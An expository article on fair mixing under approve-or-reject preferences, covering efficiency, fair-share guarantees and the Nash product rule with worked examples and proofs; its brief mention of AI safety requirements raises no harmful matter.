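# Fair mixing under approve-or-reject preferences, and what it implies for all-or-nothing AI safety requirements

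## Approving, rejecting and mixing outcomes

Fair mixing is a problem in social choice theory, which studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into a joint decision. Each member labels every possible outcome acceptable or unacceptable. The group then chooses a mixture of outcomes, such as a lottery between them or a timetable that alternates them. Researchers ask which mixtures treat everyone fairly, which ones can't be improved for one member without making another worse off, and which methods of choosing a mixture give members no reason to lie about what they find acceptable.

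The literature began with two working papers from Rice University. *Random Matching under Dichotomous Preferences* (Moulin and Bogomolnaia, 2001) studied how to pair people across the two sides of a market when each person finds each possible partner either acceptable or unacceptable. *Collective Choice under Dichotomous Preferences* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong, 2003), published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2005, used the same two-level preferences to study public decisions, where one outcome applies to everybody. Economists had worked on lotteries over public outcomes since Allan Gibbard's 1977 paper, but mostly to repair defects in ordinary voting rules, for instance by breaking ties or choosing a winner when no candidate beats every other one head to head.

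The newer work is instead motivated by fairness. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, call the choice of a single outcome "prima facie unfair". Their running example is a club that has to schedule its weekly meetings. If the club always meets at the hour that suits the most members, the same people miss every meeting, whether they are 5% of the club or 49%. A mixture of times can give larger groups more meetings that suit them without excluding anyone. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin limit this argument to frequent, low-stakes decisions, and accept that in rare, high-stakes votes a single outcome is ideal and randomization is only second best.

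### The model

There are $n$ voters and a finite list of mutually exclusive outcomes. Each voter $i$ reports an approval set $A_i$, the outcomes they find acceptable. The voter is indifferent between any two outcomes inside the set and between any two outside it. Economists call such preferences dichotomous. The set cannot be empty, since no mixture could benefit a voter who rejects everything.

A mixture $z$ gives each outcome $x$ a weight $z_x$ of zero or more, and the weights sum to 1. A voter's satisfaction probability is the total weight on that voter's approval set:

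$$U_i = \sum_{x \in A_i} z_x$$

If a club holds 50% of its meetings on Tuesdays, 30% on Wednesdays and 20% on Thursdays, a member who is free on Tuesdays and Thursdays has $U_i = 0.7$.

The word "probability" fits only one of the three standard readings of the weights. Friends who cannot agree on where to hold a party might draw lots once, with a 60% chance for one venue and 40% for another; here the weights really are probabilities. In a repeated decision they are shares of time. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences*, give the example of a department that polls its members and then holds 10% of its seminars on Wednesdays, 50% on Thursdays and 40% on Fridays. And the weights can be shares of a budget, as when a city council divides a fixed sum between local sports clubs after asking the citizens which clubs they like, which is how Aziz,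 Lederer and colleagues (2024), in *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes*, introduce the problem. (The same paper lists the names under which the problem goes: randomized social choice, fair mixing, portioning, fractional participatory budgeting and budget division. Anyone searching the literature needs all of them.)

The formula for $U_i$ is the same in all three cases, so a theorem about mixtures holds for all three, but voters experience them differently. In the rotation, a voter with $U_i = 0.2$ can attend every fifth seminar. In the budget, a fifth of the money is certain to go to clubs that this voter likes. In the lottery, the voter has a four-in-five chance of getting nothing, and after a loss it is no comfort to have had a one-in-five chance of winning. This difference affects which mixtures look attractive. People who hold a lottery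 to pick one final winner usually want as little randomness as possible, so that the result depends more on the votes than on luck. Aziz and colleagues point out that this preference tends to conflict with fairness requirements that spread the weight widely.

### Why a probability is enough

Choosing between lotteries normally requires information about how strongly people feel. Suppose a voter ranks three outcomes as good, tolerable and bad. The ranking does not show whether the voter would prefer the tolerable outcome for certain or a coin flip between the good one and the bad one. That depends on whether the voter considers "tolerable" closer to "good" or to "bad", so someone has to ask. People find such questions hard to answer, and they can easily misstate their preferences to get a better result.

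With two levels the difficulty goes away. Let the voter attach any value $g$ to an acceptable outcome and any lower value $h$ to an unacceptable one. The expected value of a mixture is then

$$g\,U_i + h\,(1 - U_i) = h + (g - h)\,U_i,$$

which rises with $U_i$ whatever $g$ and $h$ are. Two voters with the same approval set, one passionate and one nearly indifferent, therefore rank all mixtures in exactly the same way. This is why Bogomolnaia and colleagues describe the probability of a good outcome as the canonical utility in this setting.

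The conclusion requires only that a voter prefers a larger chance of an acceptable outcome to a smaller one, and doesn't depend on expected-utility theory. Echenique, Root and Sandomirskiy (2022), in *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice*, compare lotteries by stochastic dominance. A lottery is at least as good for a voter as another if, for every cut-off in the voter's ranking, it puts at least as much probability on the outcomes above the cut-off. When a ranking has many levels, this test leaves many pairs of lotteries incomparable. A dichotomous ranking has only one cut-off that matters, so every pair can be compared, again by $U_i$.

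Two voters who both have $U_i = 0.5$ have equal chances of an acceptable outcome, but a bad outcome could still hurt one of them more than the other. Fairness in this literature is about how chances (or hours, or money) are distributed, so a reader who cares about equal welfare needs a further argument to show that a fair mixture provides it.

This simple model cannot represent some real preferences. It ignores degrees of acceptability, so a meeting hour that a member loves counts the same as one the member can just about manage. It also ignores complementarities, where one outcome is worth more to a voter when it comes along with another. A citizen who approves of both the library and the sports centre has $U_i = 1$ whether the library gets all the money, the sports centre gets it all, or they split it. The ballot cannot record that the citizen wants some of each, or thinks a half-funded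 library is useless. Aziz and colleagues concede in *Fair mixing* that the model is less natural for library funding and television schedules than for club meetings, where members mostly care how many meetings they can attend.

Suksompong and Teh, in *Voting in Divisible Settings*, survey richer models in which voters rank the outcomes or report an ideal division of the budget. These models capture more of voters' preferences but require more information from them. The case for approval ballots is largely practical. Moulin (2024), in *Fair Mixing and participatory democracy*, says they simplify both the mathematics and the citizens' choice. Approval ballots work best when the underlying facts are yes-or-no, such as whether someone is free at a given hour.

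Safety requirements for AI systems can also take this form, with each stakeholder approving the configurations that meet its requirement and rejecting the rest. Whether it makes sense to meet a safety requirement in rotation or with some probability is a separate question.

### Five voters, four outcomes

A small example adapted from *Fair mixing* shows most of what can go right and wrong. Five voters choose among the outcomes a, b, c and d.

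| Voter | a | b | c | d | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | | | ✓ | $z_d$ |
| 2 | | | ✓ | ✓ | $z_c + z_d$ |
| 3 | ✓ | ✓ | | | $z_a + z_b$ |
| 4 | ✓ | | ✓ | | $z_a + z_c$ |
| 5 | | ✓ | | ✓ | $z_b + z_d$ |
| Approvals | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | |

Outcome d has the most approvals, so an ordinary approval vote elects it, and voters 3 and 4 get nothing at all.

An outcome x dominates an outcome y if everyone who approves y also approves x, and at least one more voter approves x. A sensible mixture should give no weight to a dominated outcome. The original version of the example has a fifth outcome, e, which only voters 2 and 5 approve. Both also approve d, as does voter 1, so d dominates e. Moving any weight from e to d would help voter 1 and hurt no one. None of the four outcomes in the table dominates another.

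The same idea applied to mixtures is called efficiency, or Pareto optimality. A mixture is efficient if no other mixture gives some voter a higher satisfaction probability without giving another voter a lower one. A mixture can be inefficient even if none of the outcomes it includes is dominated.

The uniform mixture puts a weight of 1/4 on each of the four outcomes. Voter 1, who approves only d, has a satisfaction probability of 1/4, and everyone else has 1/2. Moving the weight on b to a, and the weight on c to d, leaves 1/2 on a and 1/2 on d. The other four voters stay at 1/2, because each loses 1/4 on one outcome and gains 1/4 on another. Voter 2 loses on c and gains on d, voter 3 loses on b and gains on a, voter 4 loses on c and gains on a, and voter 5 loses on b and gains on d. Voter 1's probability rises to 1/2, so the uniform mixture left voter 1 worse off than necessary without helping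 anyone else.

Any mix that gives positive weight to both b and c can be improved. If $\alpha$ is the smaller of those two weights, we can lower the weights of b and c by $\alpha$ each and raise the weights of a and d by $\alpha$ each. Voter 1 gains $\alpha$ and nobody loses.

Echenique and colleagues, who use the same example with different labels, explain why the trap is easy to fall into. Giving all the weight to b is efficient, and so is giving it all to c. Suppose one faction wants b, another wants c, and they toss a fair coin to decide. Whichever way the coin lands, no other outcome would have been better for some voters and worse for none, so the lottery is efficient ex post. But it is not efficient ex ante, because before the toss voter 1 would prefer a coin flip between a and d, and the other voters are indifferent. From here on, "efficient" without qualification means efficient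 ex ante, which is the more demanding standard.

### Recognizing an efficient mixture

Every mixture that does not combine b and c is efficient. The proof uses a fact that Brandl and colleagues state for the model in general. A mixture is efficient exactly when we can give each voter a positive weight so that the mixture maximizes the weighted sum of satisfaction probabilities. To maximize such a sum, a mixture must put all its probability on outcomes whose approving voters have the highest total weight.

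If voter 3 counts double and the others count once in the five-voter example, a, b and d each score 3 and c scores 2. Every mixture of a, b and d then reaches the maximum weighted sum of 3. These mixtures are efficient, because a mixture that helped someone and hurt no one would have to exceed that maximum. Counting voter 4 double instead gives a, c and d a score of 3 and b a score of 2, so every mixture of a, c and d is efficient too. No choice of importances works for a mixture that includes both b and c, because the scores of a and d always add up to more than those of b and c, by exactly voter 1's importance. A mixture in this example is therefore efficient if and only if it leaves out at least one of b and c.

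This also shows that efficiency depends only on which outcomes receive weight, not on how much they receive. Any mixture that gives b and c even 1% each is inefficient, though the waste is then small.

### When undominated outcomes are always safe to mix

No such example can have fewer outcomes or fewer voters. Duddy (2015) proved in *Fair sharing under dichotomous preferences* that every mixture of undominated outcomes is efficient when there are at most three outcomes or at most four voters.

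The three-outcome case has a short proof. Any change of weights among three outcomes either takes weight from only one outcome or gives weight to only one. Suppose it takes weight only from b. If the change hurts nobody, every voter who approves b must also approve every outcome that gains weight, since otherwise that voter would lose. If the change also helps somebody, that person approves a gaining outcome but not b, so that outcome dominates b. The same argument works in reverse when only one outcome gains weight. With four outcomes, a change can take weight from two and give it to two, as in the shift from b and c to a and d.

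*Fair mixing* gives another safe case, for any number of voters and outcomes, in which the outcomes stand in a line and each voter approves an unbroken stretch of it. Meeting hours are like this if every member is free for one continuous part of the day. We can leave out the dominated outcomes, merge any that have identical supporters, and number the rest from 1. Some voter approves outcome 1 but not outcome 2, since otherwise 2 would dominate 1. Because approvals are unbroken, this voter approves outcome 1 alone, so if a change of weights hurts nobody, the weight on 1 cannot fall. Some voter approves 2 but not 3, and hence approves either just 2 or both 1 and 2. Either way, the combined weight on 1 and 2 cannot fall. By the same reasoning, the combined weight on the first $k$ outcomes cannot fall for any $k$. Starting from the far end shows that the combined weight on the remaining outcomes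 cannot fall either. Since these two combined weights sum to 1, neither can rise, so the weight on every outcome stays the same.

The five-voter example fails this condition. Voters 2 to 5 approve the pairs c–d, a–b, a–c and b–d respectively. Four outcomes in a line have only three neighbouring pairs, so no ordering can make all four approval sets unbroken.

Outside these cases, one has to check whether a given mixture is efficient. The check finds the reallocation of weights that maximizes the voters' total gain in satisfaction probability without lowering anyone's. As Moulin notes, this is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves quickly even with many voters and outcomes. The mixture is efficient if the largest possible total gain is zero; otherwise, the solution is a better mixture.

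## What counts as a fair share for a person or a group

In the five-voter example, putting all the weight on d is efficient, but voters 3 and 4 get nothing, so efficiency is not enough to make a mixture fair. Researchers therefore add guarantees, which are lower bounds on what a voter or group must receive. Most of these guarantees build on the idea that each of the $n$ voters owns $1/n$ of the decision and can use it on outcomes they approve. In *Fair mixing*, Aziz and colleagues trace this idea to the earliest mathematical papers on dividing a cake. The guarantees differ mainly in what a group can claim when its members pool their shares.

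Sometimes people literally own the share they direct. *Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) starts from an Italian scheme that lets taxpayers direct 0.5% of their income tax to a non-profit organization. In 2017, more than 10 million people took part, and the scheme paid out more than 300 million euros. Each taxpayer names one organization. If they could list several, the state would need a rule for combining the lists, and taxpayers whose money went to organizations they hadn't listed might well stop taking part. In a vote on meeting hours, nobody has paid anything in, so giving each person a $1/n$ share rests on a claim that they have equal standing, which someone could reasonably dispute.

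### Guarantees for one voter, and for identical voters

Positive share, the weakest guarantee, requires $U_i > 0$ for every voter $i$. In the five-voter example, putting 9/10 on d and 1/10 on a meets it because voters 3 and 4 each get 1/10, but a mixture that gave them one chance in a million would also meet it. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, call it a minimal axiom. It is useful mostly in impossibility theorems, where a weaker requirement makes the result stronger.

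Individual fair share requires each voter to get at least what their own share could buy:

$$U_i \ge \frac{1}{n} \quad \text{for every voter } i.$$

With five voters the floor is 1/5, so the mixture above fails, but a mixture with weight 4/5 on d and 1/5 on a passes. Some mixture always meets this guarantee, because each voter can name one approved outcome and each outcome can get a weight of $1/n$ for every voter who named it.

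Individual fair share ignores how many people want the same thing. Suppose 99 members of a club are free only on Tuesdays and one member is free only on Wednesdays. If the club alternates between the two days, everyone has a satisfaction probability of 1/2, far above the floor of 1/100. But the 99 members own 99% of the decision between them and get only half the meetings. Unanimous fair share rules this out. If all members of a group $S$ of $s$ voters have the same approval set, then

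$$U_i \ge \frac{s}{n} \quad \text{for every } i \in S.$$

In the club, this leaves only one mixture, with 99% of the meetings on Tuesdays and 1% on Wednesdays. The guarantee may favor majorities less than it appears to. Aziz and colleagues point out that large groups seldom have identical preferences, so they expect it to matter more for small groups.

### Groups that agree only in part

Two voters no longer count as identical if one of them approves a single extra outcome. In the five-voter example, no two voters have the same approval set, so unanimous fair share requires nothing beyond individual fair share. The mixture of 4/5 on d and 1/5 on a satisfies both. Yet voters 3 and 4, who make up two fifths of the electorate, both reject d, and only a fifth of the weight goes to outcomes that either of them approves.

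Group fair share covers such cases. For every group $S$ of $s$ voters, whatever their approval sets, it requires

$$\sum_{x \in \bigcup_{i \in S} A_i} z_x \ge \frac{s}{n}.$$

The left-hand side is the total weight on outcomes that at least one member approves. For voters 3 and 4 those outcomes are a, b and c, which must get at least 2/5 between them. When all the approval sets in the group are the same, the sum is simply each member's satisfaction probability, so group fair share implies unanimous fair share. (Duddy proposed the same condition independently under the name "proportional share".)

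Group fair share is easier to picture as a way of dividing a mixture among the voters. A mixture is decomposable if we can split it into $n$ parts, each with a total weight of $1/n$, and give each voter a part containing only outcomes that voter approves. In *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences*, Brandl and colleagues state that a mixture is decomposable exactly when it satisfies group fair share. One of their examples has the same structure as the five-voter example. Voters 1, 2 and 5 each put their 1/5 on d, voter 3 divides 1/5 equally between a and b, and voter 4 divides 1/5 equally between a and c. The result is 3/5 on d, 1/5 on a, and 1/10 each on b and c. A mixture with 4/5 on d and 1/5 on a can't be split this way, because voters 3 and 4 would need a total of 2/5 from a.

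One direction of the equivalence is immediate. If each voter's part contains only outcomes that voter approves, then the parts of any $s$ voters add up to $s/n$, all on outcomes that at least one of them approves.

For the other half, we start with a mixture that satisfies group fair share and divide as much of its weight as possible among the $n$ voters, giving each voter only approved outcomes and at most $1/n$ in total. If one voter, Ann, still has less than $1/n$, then no weight can be left on any outcome she approves, or she could take it. The voters who hold the weight on those outcomes can't approve an outcome with weight left over either, because they could take some of it and give Ann an equal amount of weight on outcomes she approves. The same is true of whoever holds weight on the outcomes that those voters approve, and so on. Ann and everyone reached this way form a group of $s$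 voters, who together hold all the weight on every outcome that any of them approves. Since Ann has less than $1/n$ and nobody has more than $1/n$, this weight is less than $s/n$, which contradicts group fair share. So every voter gets exactly $1/n$, and the $n$ parts add up to the whole mixture.

Because of this equivalence, a single valid split is enough to show that every group gets its fair share. Checking directly would mean checking every group, and 30 voters form more than a billion of them. A split also shows each participant where their share went. Brandl and colleagues argue in *Funding Public Projects* that this is essential when no central body collects the money and the mixture is only a recommendation, because donors would probably ignore advice to fund a project they reject.

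### What decomposability misses

A decomposable mixture can still waste an opportunity for voters to cooperate. In *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes*, Aziz and colleagues give an example with six voters in three pairs. Each pair has its own project, which both members approve. One member of each pair also approves a single shared project. If each pair's own project gets a third of the budget, the mixture is decomposable because every pair funds its own project, and everyone has a satisfaction probability of 1/3.

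But the three voters who approve the shared project own half the budget, and if they spent it all on that project, each of them would have 1/2. Group fair share does not rule out the mixture, because it counts money for any project that at least one of them approves as money for the group, and the whole budget goes to such projects. Efficiency does not rule it out either. If the three voters who approve only their own pair's project count double, all four projects have a weighted approval score of 3, so the mixture is efficient by the test in the previous section.

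Two stronger guarantees handle this example, in different ways.

### Average fair share

Average fair share applies to every group $S$ whose $s$ members all approve at least one common outcome. It requires

$$\frac{1}{s} \sum_{i \in S} U_i \ge \frac{s}{n}.$$

The right-hand side is what each member would get if the group put its combined share on the common outcome. The three neighbours in the last example get an average of 1/3 but are entitled to 1/2, so the mixture fails.

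It is impossible in general to promise $s/n$ to every member, rather than only on average. Suppose three voters approve {a}, {a,b} and {b}. The first two both approve a, so the stronger promise would give the first voter 2/3, all of it on a. The last two both approve b, so the third voter would need 2/3 on b. The weights would add up to 4/3, more than the available 1. Averages avoid this conflict because the second voter's satisfaction counts towards both groups. Individual members still have some protection, since the average guarantee also applies to every smaller group inside $S$. This includes each voter alone, so nobody gets less than $1/n$.

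In the five-voter example, average fair share leaves only one mixture. Voters 1, 2 and 5 all approve d, and voters 3 and 4 both approve a. Moulin lists the two resulting requirements: the first group must average at least 3/5 and the second at least 2/5. Written in terms of the weights, they are

$$z_b + z_c + 3z_d \ge \frac{9}{5}, \qquad 2z_a + z_b + z_c \ge \frac{4}{5}.$$

Adding them gives $2z_a + 2z_b + 2z_c + 3z_d \ge 13/5$. The four weights sum to 1, so the left-hand side equals $2 + z_d$, and $z_d \ge 3/5$. That leaves at most 2/5 for a, b and c together. By the second inequality, $2z_a + z_b + z_c \ge 4/5$, so $z_a$ must be at least 2/5. The only possibility is 2/5 on a, 3/5 on d and nothing on b or c.

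This mixture passes the remaining checks. Voters 3 and 5 approve b, and voters 2 and 4 approve c. Each pair averages 1/2, above the required 2/5. Group fair share is much looser here, even combined with efficiency. It also permits, for example, 2/5 on a, 1/5 on b and 2/5 on d, where voters 1, 2 and 5 average only 7/15.

### Core fair share

The other strong guarantee adapts a standard idea from game theory, the core. Suppose a group of $s$ voters could leave with its share $s/n$ of the total weight and spend it on any mixture it liked, receiving nothing from the voters who stay behind. A mixture $z$ satisfies core fair share if no group would want to leave. Formally, there is no group $S$ and no mixture $z'$ such that

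$$\frac{s}{n}\,U_i(z') \ge U_i(z) \quad \text{for every } i \in S,$$

with a strict inequality for at least one member. The three neighbours would want to leave, since half the budget spent on the shared project would raise each of them from 1/3 to 1/2.

If $S$ contains everybody, the condition requires that no other mixture helps someone and hurts no one, so core fair share includes efficiency. Average fair share allows inefficient mixtures. For example, when three voters approve {a}, {a,b} and {b}, a mixture could give a and b 49% each and waste 2% on an outcome that nobody approves. The first two voters would average 73.5%, as would the last two, and average fair share requires only 66.7% for each pair.

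Core fair share also implies group fair share. If the outcomes that a group's members approve had a total weight below $s/n$, the group could leave and scale up the weights on those outcomes until they reached $s/n$. That would help every member who had anything before and hurt nobody. (If the total were zero, spending the share on any approved outcome would do.)

### Neither strong guarantee implies the other

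Aziz and colleagues show in *Fair mixing* that a mixture can satisfy average fair share but fail core fair share. Four voters approve {a}, {a,b}, {b} and {c} respectively, and the mixture puts weights of 7/20, 7/20 and 3/10 on a, b and c. The voters' satisfaction probabilities are then 7/20, 14/20, 7/20 and 6/20. Average fair share holds because each voter gets more than 1/4, and the two pairs with an option in common (the first and second voters, who share a, and the second and third, who share b) each average 21/40, just above the required 1/2. Core fair share fails because the first three voters are together entitled to 3/4 of the total weight. If they split it equally between a and b, they would get 3/8, 3/4 and 3/8, which is more than each gets from the mixture.

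The same mixture fails group fair share, because outcomes a and b together receive only 7/10, while the first three voters are entitled to 3/4. So average fair share, though strict in the five-voter example, does not guarantee that a mixture is decomposable. It applies only to groups with an outcome that every member approves, and these three voters have no such outcome.

In the opposite direction, a mix that no group would want to leave can still fail average fair share. Suppose four voters approve {a}, {a,b}, {b} and {b}, and a and b each get weight 1/2. The last three voters all approve b, so they can claim an average satisfaction probability of 3/4, but their average is (1 + 1/2 + 1/2)/3, or 2/3. No group would want to leave, because the second voter already has a satisfaction probability of 1 and would lose by joining any group smaller than the whole electorate, and groups without that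 voter can't improve on the current mix. The last two voters could put only 1/2 on b, as now. If the first voter joined them, they would control 3/4 of the weight but would need 1/2 on each option to avoid losses. Smaller groups that include the first voter also have too little weight. For all four voters together, moving weight between a and b always hurts someone.

The two cases show where the guarantees differ. Under core fair share, a fully satisfied voter has no reason to help like-minded voters who are worse off. Average fair share still counts that voter's share towards the group's claim.

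Aziz and colleagues, in their paper on payment schemes, bound the gap between core fair share and average fair share. A mixture that satisfies core fair share always gives a group with a common outcome at least half the average satisfaction that average fair share requires. Suppose the group has $s$ of the $n$ voters. At least one member must already have $s/n$, or the group would leave and put its share of the probability on that outcome. Set that member aside, and by the same reasoning one of the others must have at least $(s-1)/n$. Repeating this for every member gives a total of at least $s(s+1)/(2n)$, so the average is at least $(s+1)/(2n)$. The bound in the other direction is weaker and loosens as the electorate grows. If a mixture satisfies average fair share, no group could leave and multiply every member's satisfaction probability by more than $1 + \ln n$, which is about 2.6 for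 five voters and 7.9 for a thousand.

It is not obvious that any mixture should satisfy both guarantees at once, but one always exists, because the Nash product rule finds it.

### Should numbers count?

Unanimous fair share and the stronger guarantees give larger groups larger claims. In the club with 99 Tuesday members and one Wednesday member, unanimous fair share gives the Wednesday member 1% of the meetings. The egalitarian rule, which maximizes the lowest satisfaction probability, gives that member half. No mixture can do both, so the club has to decide whether a larger group should get a larger share.

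Aziz and colleagues describe a case where a group's size should not affect its share, in which a club must provide important training to its members. Each person needs the training regardless of how many others are free on the same day, and a 99th Tuesday session is worth little to someone who has already attended several, so it makes sense to treat 99 people with the same timetable as one person.

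For most public decisions, the argument favors giving larger groups a larger share. If everyone owns an equal share, 99 people own 99 times as much as one, and giving the Wednesday member half the meetings gives that member 50 times one person's share. Moulin considers it a fatal flaw of the egalitarian rule that one person's preference has as much effect as the same preference held by a thousand. The rule also has a practical problem with turnout, because a voter can stay home without changing the result as long as someone with the same approval set votes. Aziz and colleagues worry that many people would then not bother to vote, and that the vote would misrepresent what the public wants. And where participants contribute their own money, as the Italian taxpayers do, it seems that adding contributors to a group should increase what the group receives.

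Giving larger groups a larger share lets whoever draws up the list of voters have some control over the result. If the voters are organizations, one that splits into two doubles its claim, while under the egalitarian rule the split has no effect. This literature mostly does not address the problem because it takes the list of voters as given.

Both mixtures in the club example satisfy individual fair share, so it is common ground and can't settle the dispute. Someone who wants equal protection for each person will find it too weak and favor the egalitarian rule itself, because the floor of $1/n$ falls as the electorate grows, and 1% of the meetings may be useless to a member who needs ten sessions a year. Someone who thinks a group's size should matter can choose among three guarantees. Group fair share fits the view that people's shares should go only to things they approve. Average fair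 share goes further and rewards a group for having an outcome that all its members accept. Core fair share ties a group's claim to what it could achieve on its own, which makes it the natural choice where members could actually withdraw their money and spend it elsewhere.

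## Why maximizing the product protects groups

The Nash product rule chooses the mixture with the largest product of satisfaction probabilities, $U_1 \times U_2 \times \cdots \times U_n$. The name comes from John Nash, who proposed maximizing a product of utilities in 1950 as a solution to bargaining problems. Since the logarithm turns a product into a sum, the same mixture maximizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln U_i.$$

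Raising a voter's satisfaction probability from $U_i$ by a small amount $\delta$ adds about $\delta / U_i$ to the sum of logarithms, so a gain counts relative to what the voter already has. Moving one voter from 10% to 11% counts the same as moving another from 50% to 55%. The rule also gives every voter a positive satisfaction probability, because a single zero would make the whole product zero. The uniform mixture over all outcomes always does better than that, since everyone approves at least one outcome.

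In the five-voter example, putting all the weight on d gives a product of 0. The uniform mixture gives about 0.016, and an even split between a and d gives 0.031. Putting 2/5 on a and 3/5 on d gives 0.035, which the check below confirms is the maximum.

### One best profile

A profile of satisfaction probabilities $(U_1, \dots, U_n)$ is feasible if some mixture produces it. Blending two mixtures in any proportion gives every voter the corresponding weighted average of their two satisfaction probabilities, so any weighted average of two feasible profiles is also feasible. The feasible profiles therefore form a convex set.

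Only one profile can have the largest product. Suppose two different profiles tied for it. The logarithm curves downward, so the logarithm of the average of two different numbers is larger than the average of their logarithms. The half-and-half blend of the two profiles would then have a larger product than either, which is impossible. The best profile is also efficient. All its entries are positive, so a mixture that raised one of them and lowered none would have a larger product.

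Several mixtures can still produce the same best profile. Brandl and colleagues give an example with four voters, which has the same structure as the five-voter example without voter 1. The four voters approve {c,d}, {a,b}, {a,c} and {b,d}. Each voter gets 1/2 if a and d share the weight equally, or if b and c do. Any blend of these two mixtures also gives each voter 1/2.

### The central inequality

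Almost everything the rule guarantees follows from one inequality. Let $U^*$ be the profile that the rule chooses and $U$ any other feasible profile. Start from the chosen mixture and shift a small fraction $t$ of the total weight to the other one. Voter $i$ then has a satisfaction probability of $U^*_i + t\,(U_i - U^*_i)$, and the sum of logarithms is

$$g(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\bigl(U^*_i + t\,(U_i - U^*_i)\bigr).$$

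This sum is largest at $t = 0$, so it can't be rising there. Its slope at that point is

$$g'(0) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{U_i - U^*_i}{U^*_i} \le 0.$$

Each term equals $U_i / U^*_i - 1$, and there are $n$ of them. Hence

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{U_i}{U^*_i} \le n.$$

Switching to another mixture multiplies each voter's satisfaction probability by some factor, and by the inequality these factors average at most 1. If the switch triples one voter's chances, other voters' chances must fall enough to keep the average at or below 1.

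*Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues, 2026) traces the condition to Frank Kelly's 1997 work on allocating network resources, where it is called proportional fairness. The paper also states the converse, that a mixture satisfying the inequality must maximize the product. This holds because the geometric mean of a set of numbers never exceeds their ordinary average. If the factors average at most 1, their product is at most 1, so the other mixture's product is no larger.

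To use the inequality as a test, it is enough to compare the chosen mixture with each single outcome, since every other mixture is a weighted average of those. If all the weight is on outcome $x$, the voters who approve $x$ have a satisfaction probability of 1 and the others have 0. The test is therefore

$$\sum_{i \,:\, x \in A_i} \frac{1}{U^*_i} \le n \quad \text{for every outcome } x.$$

Every outcome with positive weight must meet this limit exactly. The average of the left-hand sides under the chosen weights is $\sum_i U^*_i / U^*_i = n$. Since no left-hand side exceeds $n$, the average would be less than $n$ if any outcome with positive weight fell below the limit.

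In the five-voter example, suppose only a and d receive weight. The product is then $z_d^3 z_a^2$, which is largest at $z_d = 3/5$ and $z_a = 2/5$. The five satisfaction probabilities are 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, and the test gives the following sums.

| Outcome | Weight | Approved by voters | Sum of $1/U_i$ over those voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2/5 | 3, 4 | 2.5 + 2.5 = 5 |
| b | 0 | 3, 5 | 2.5 + 1.67 = 4.17 |
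| c | 0 | 2, 4 | 1.67 + 2.5 = 4.17 |
| d | 3/5 | 1, 2, 5 | 1.67 + 1.67 + 1.67 = 5 |

No sum exceeds 5, so leaving out b and c was right. This is the mixture that average fair share required in the previous section.

### Why no group wants to leave

To prove core fair share, suppose that a group $S$ of $s$ voters did want to leave and spend its share $s/n$ on a mixture $z'$. Then $\frac{s}{n}\,U_i(z') \ge U^*_i$ for every member, and the inequality is strict for at least one. Dividing by $U^*_i$ and multiplying by $n/s$ gives

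$$\frac{U_i(z')}{U^*_i} \ge \frac{n}{s} \quad \text{for every } i \in S,$$

again with at least one strict inequality. Adding up the $s$ members gives a total above $n$. The voters outside $S$ can only add to this total, since their ratios are never negative. So the ratios of all $n$ voters sum to more than $n$, which contradicts the central inequality.

In the previous section's example of three pairs of neighbours, the three supporters of the shared project had 1/3 each but could have had 1/2 by leaving. The Nash product rule gives each of the four projects a quarter of the budget. The three supporters then have 1/2 each, as much as they could get by leaving, and the other three have 1/4 each. This solution passes the test because the sum is 4 + 2 = 6 for each pair's project and 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 for the shared project, both equal to the number of voters.

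The voters who approve only one project go down from 1/3 to 1/4, which is still well above the 1/6 each of them owns.

### Each voter's part of the mixture

Core fair share implies group fair share, so the chosen mixture is decomposable, and Brandl and colleagues give an explicit way to split it among the voters. Voter $i$ contributes

$$\frac{1}{n} \cdot \frac{z_x}{U^*_i}$$

to each approved outcome $x$. Voters therefore divide their share in proportion to the satisfaction they get from each outcome. Among the neighbours, a supporter of the shared project gets half of her satisfaction from it and half from her pair's project, so she gives 1/12 of the budget to each. The contributions to an outcome add up to its weight because the sum of $1/U^*_i$ over its supporters is exactly $n$ whenever the weight is positive.

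Kroer and Peters (2025), in *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps*, describe this arrangement as a market. Each voter has a budget of $1/n$ and pays a personal price of $1/(nU^*_i)$ per unit of weight on approved outcomes and nothing for weight on unapproved ones. At this price, the budget buys exactly $U^*_i$ units of approved weight, so no voter can afford anything better than the chosen mixture. The central inequality ensures that the voters' prices for any outcome add up to at most 1, and to exactly 1 if the outcome receives weight. Economists call this a Lindahl equilibrium, after Erik Lindahl's 1919 proposal for personalized taxes.

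### Groups that share an outcome

The proof of average fair share needs one more fact. For any positive numbers $u_1, \dots, u_s$,

$$\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{s} u_i\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{s} \frac{1}{u_i}\Bigr) \ge s^2.$$

This is a case of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Multiplying out gives $s$ terms equal to 1, plus a term $u_i/u_j + u_j/u_i$ for each of the $s(s-1)/2$ pairs. A positive number and its reciprocal add up to at least 2, so the total is at least $s + s(s-1) = s^2$.

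Now let $S$ be a group of $s$ voters who all approve an outcome $x$. The test for $x$ says that the sum of $1/U^*_i$ over all its supporters is at most $n$, so the sum over the members of $S$ is at most $n$ too. Combining the two facts gives

$$\sum_{i \in S} U^*_i \;\ge\; \frac{s^2}{\sum_{i \in S} 1/U^*_i} \;\ge\; \frac{s^2}{n}.$$

Dividing by $s$ shows that the group's average satisfaction probability is at least $s/n$, as average fair share requires.

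Aziz and colleagues, who give this proof in *Fair mixing*, derive it from a more general bound that doesn't require a common outcome. For any group $S$ and any feasible profile $U$,

$$\sum_{i \in S} U^*_i \ge \frac{1}{n}\Bigl(\sum_{i \in S} \sqrt{U_i}\Bigr)^2.$$

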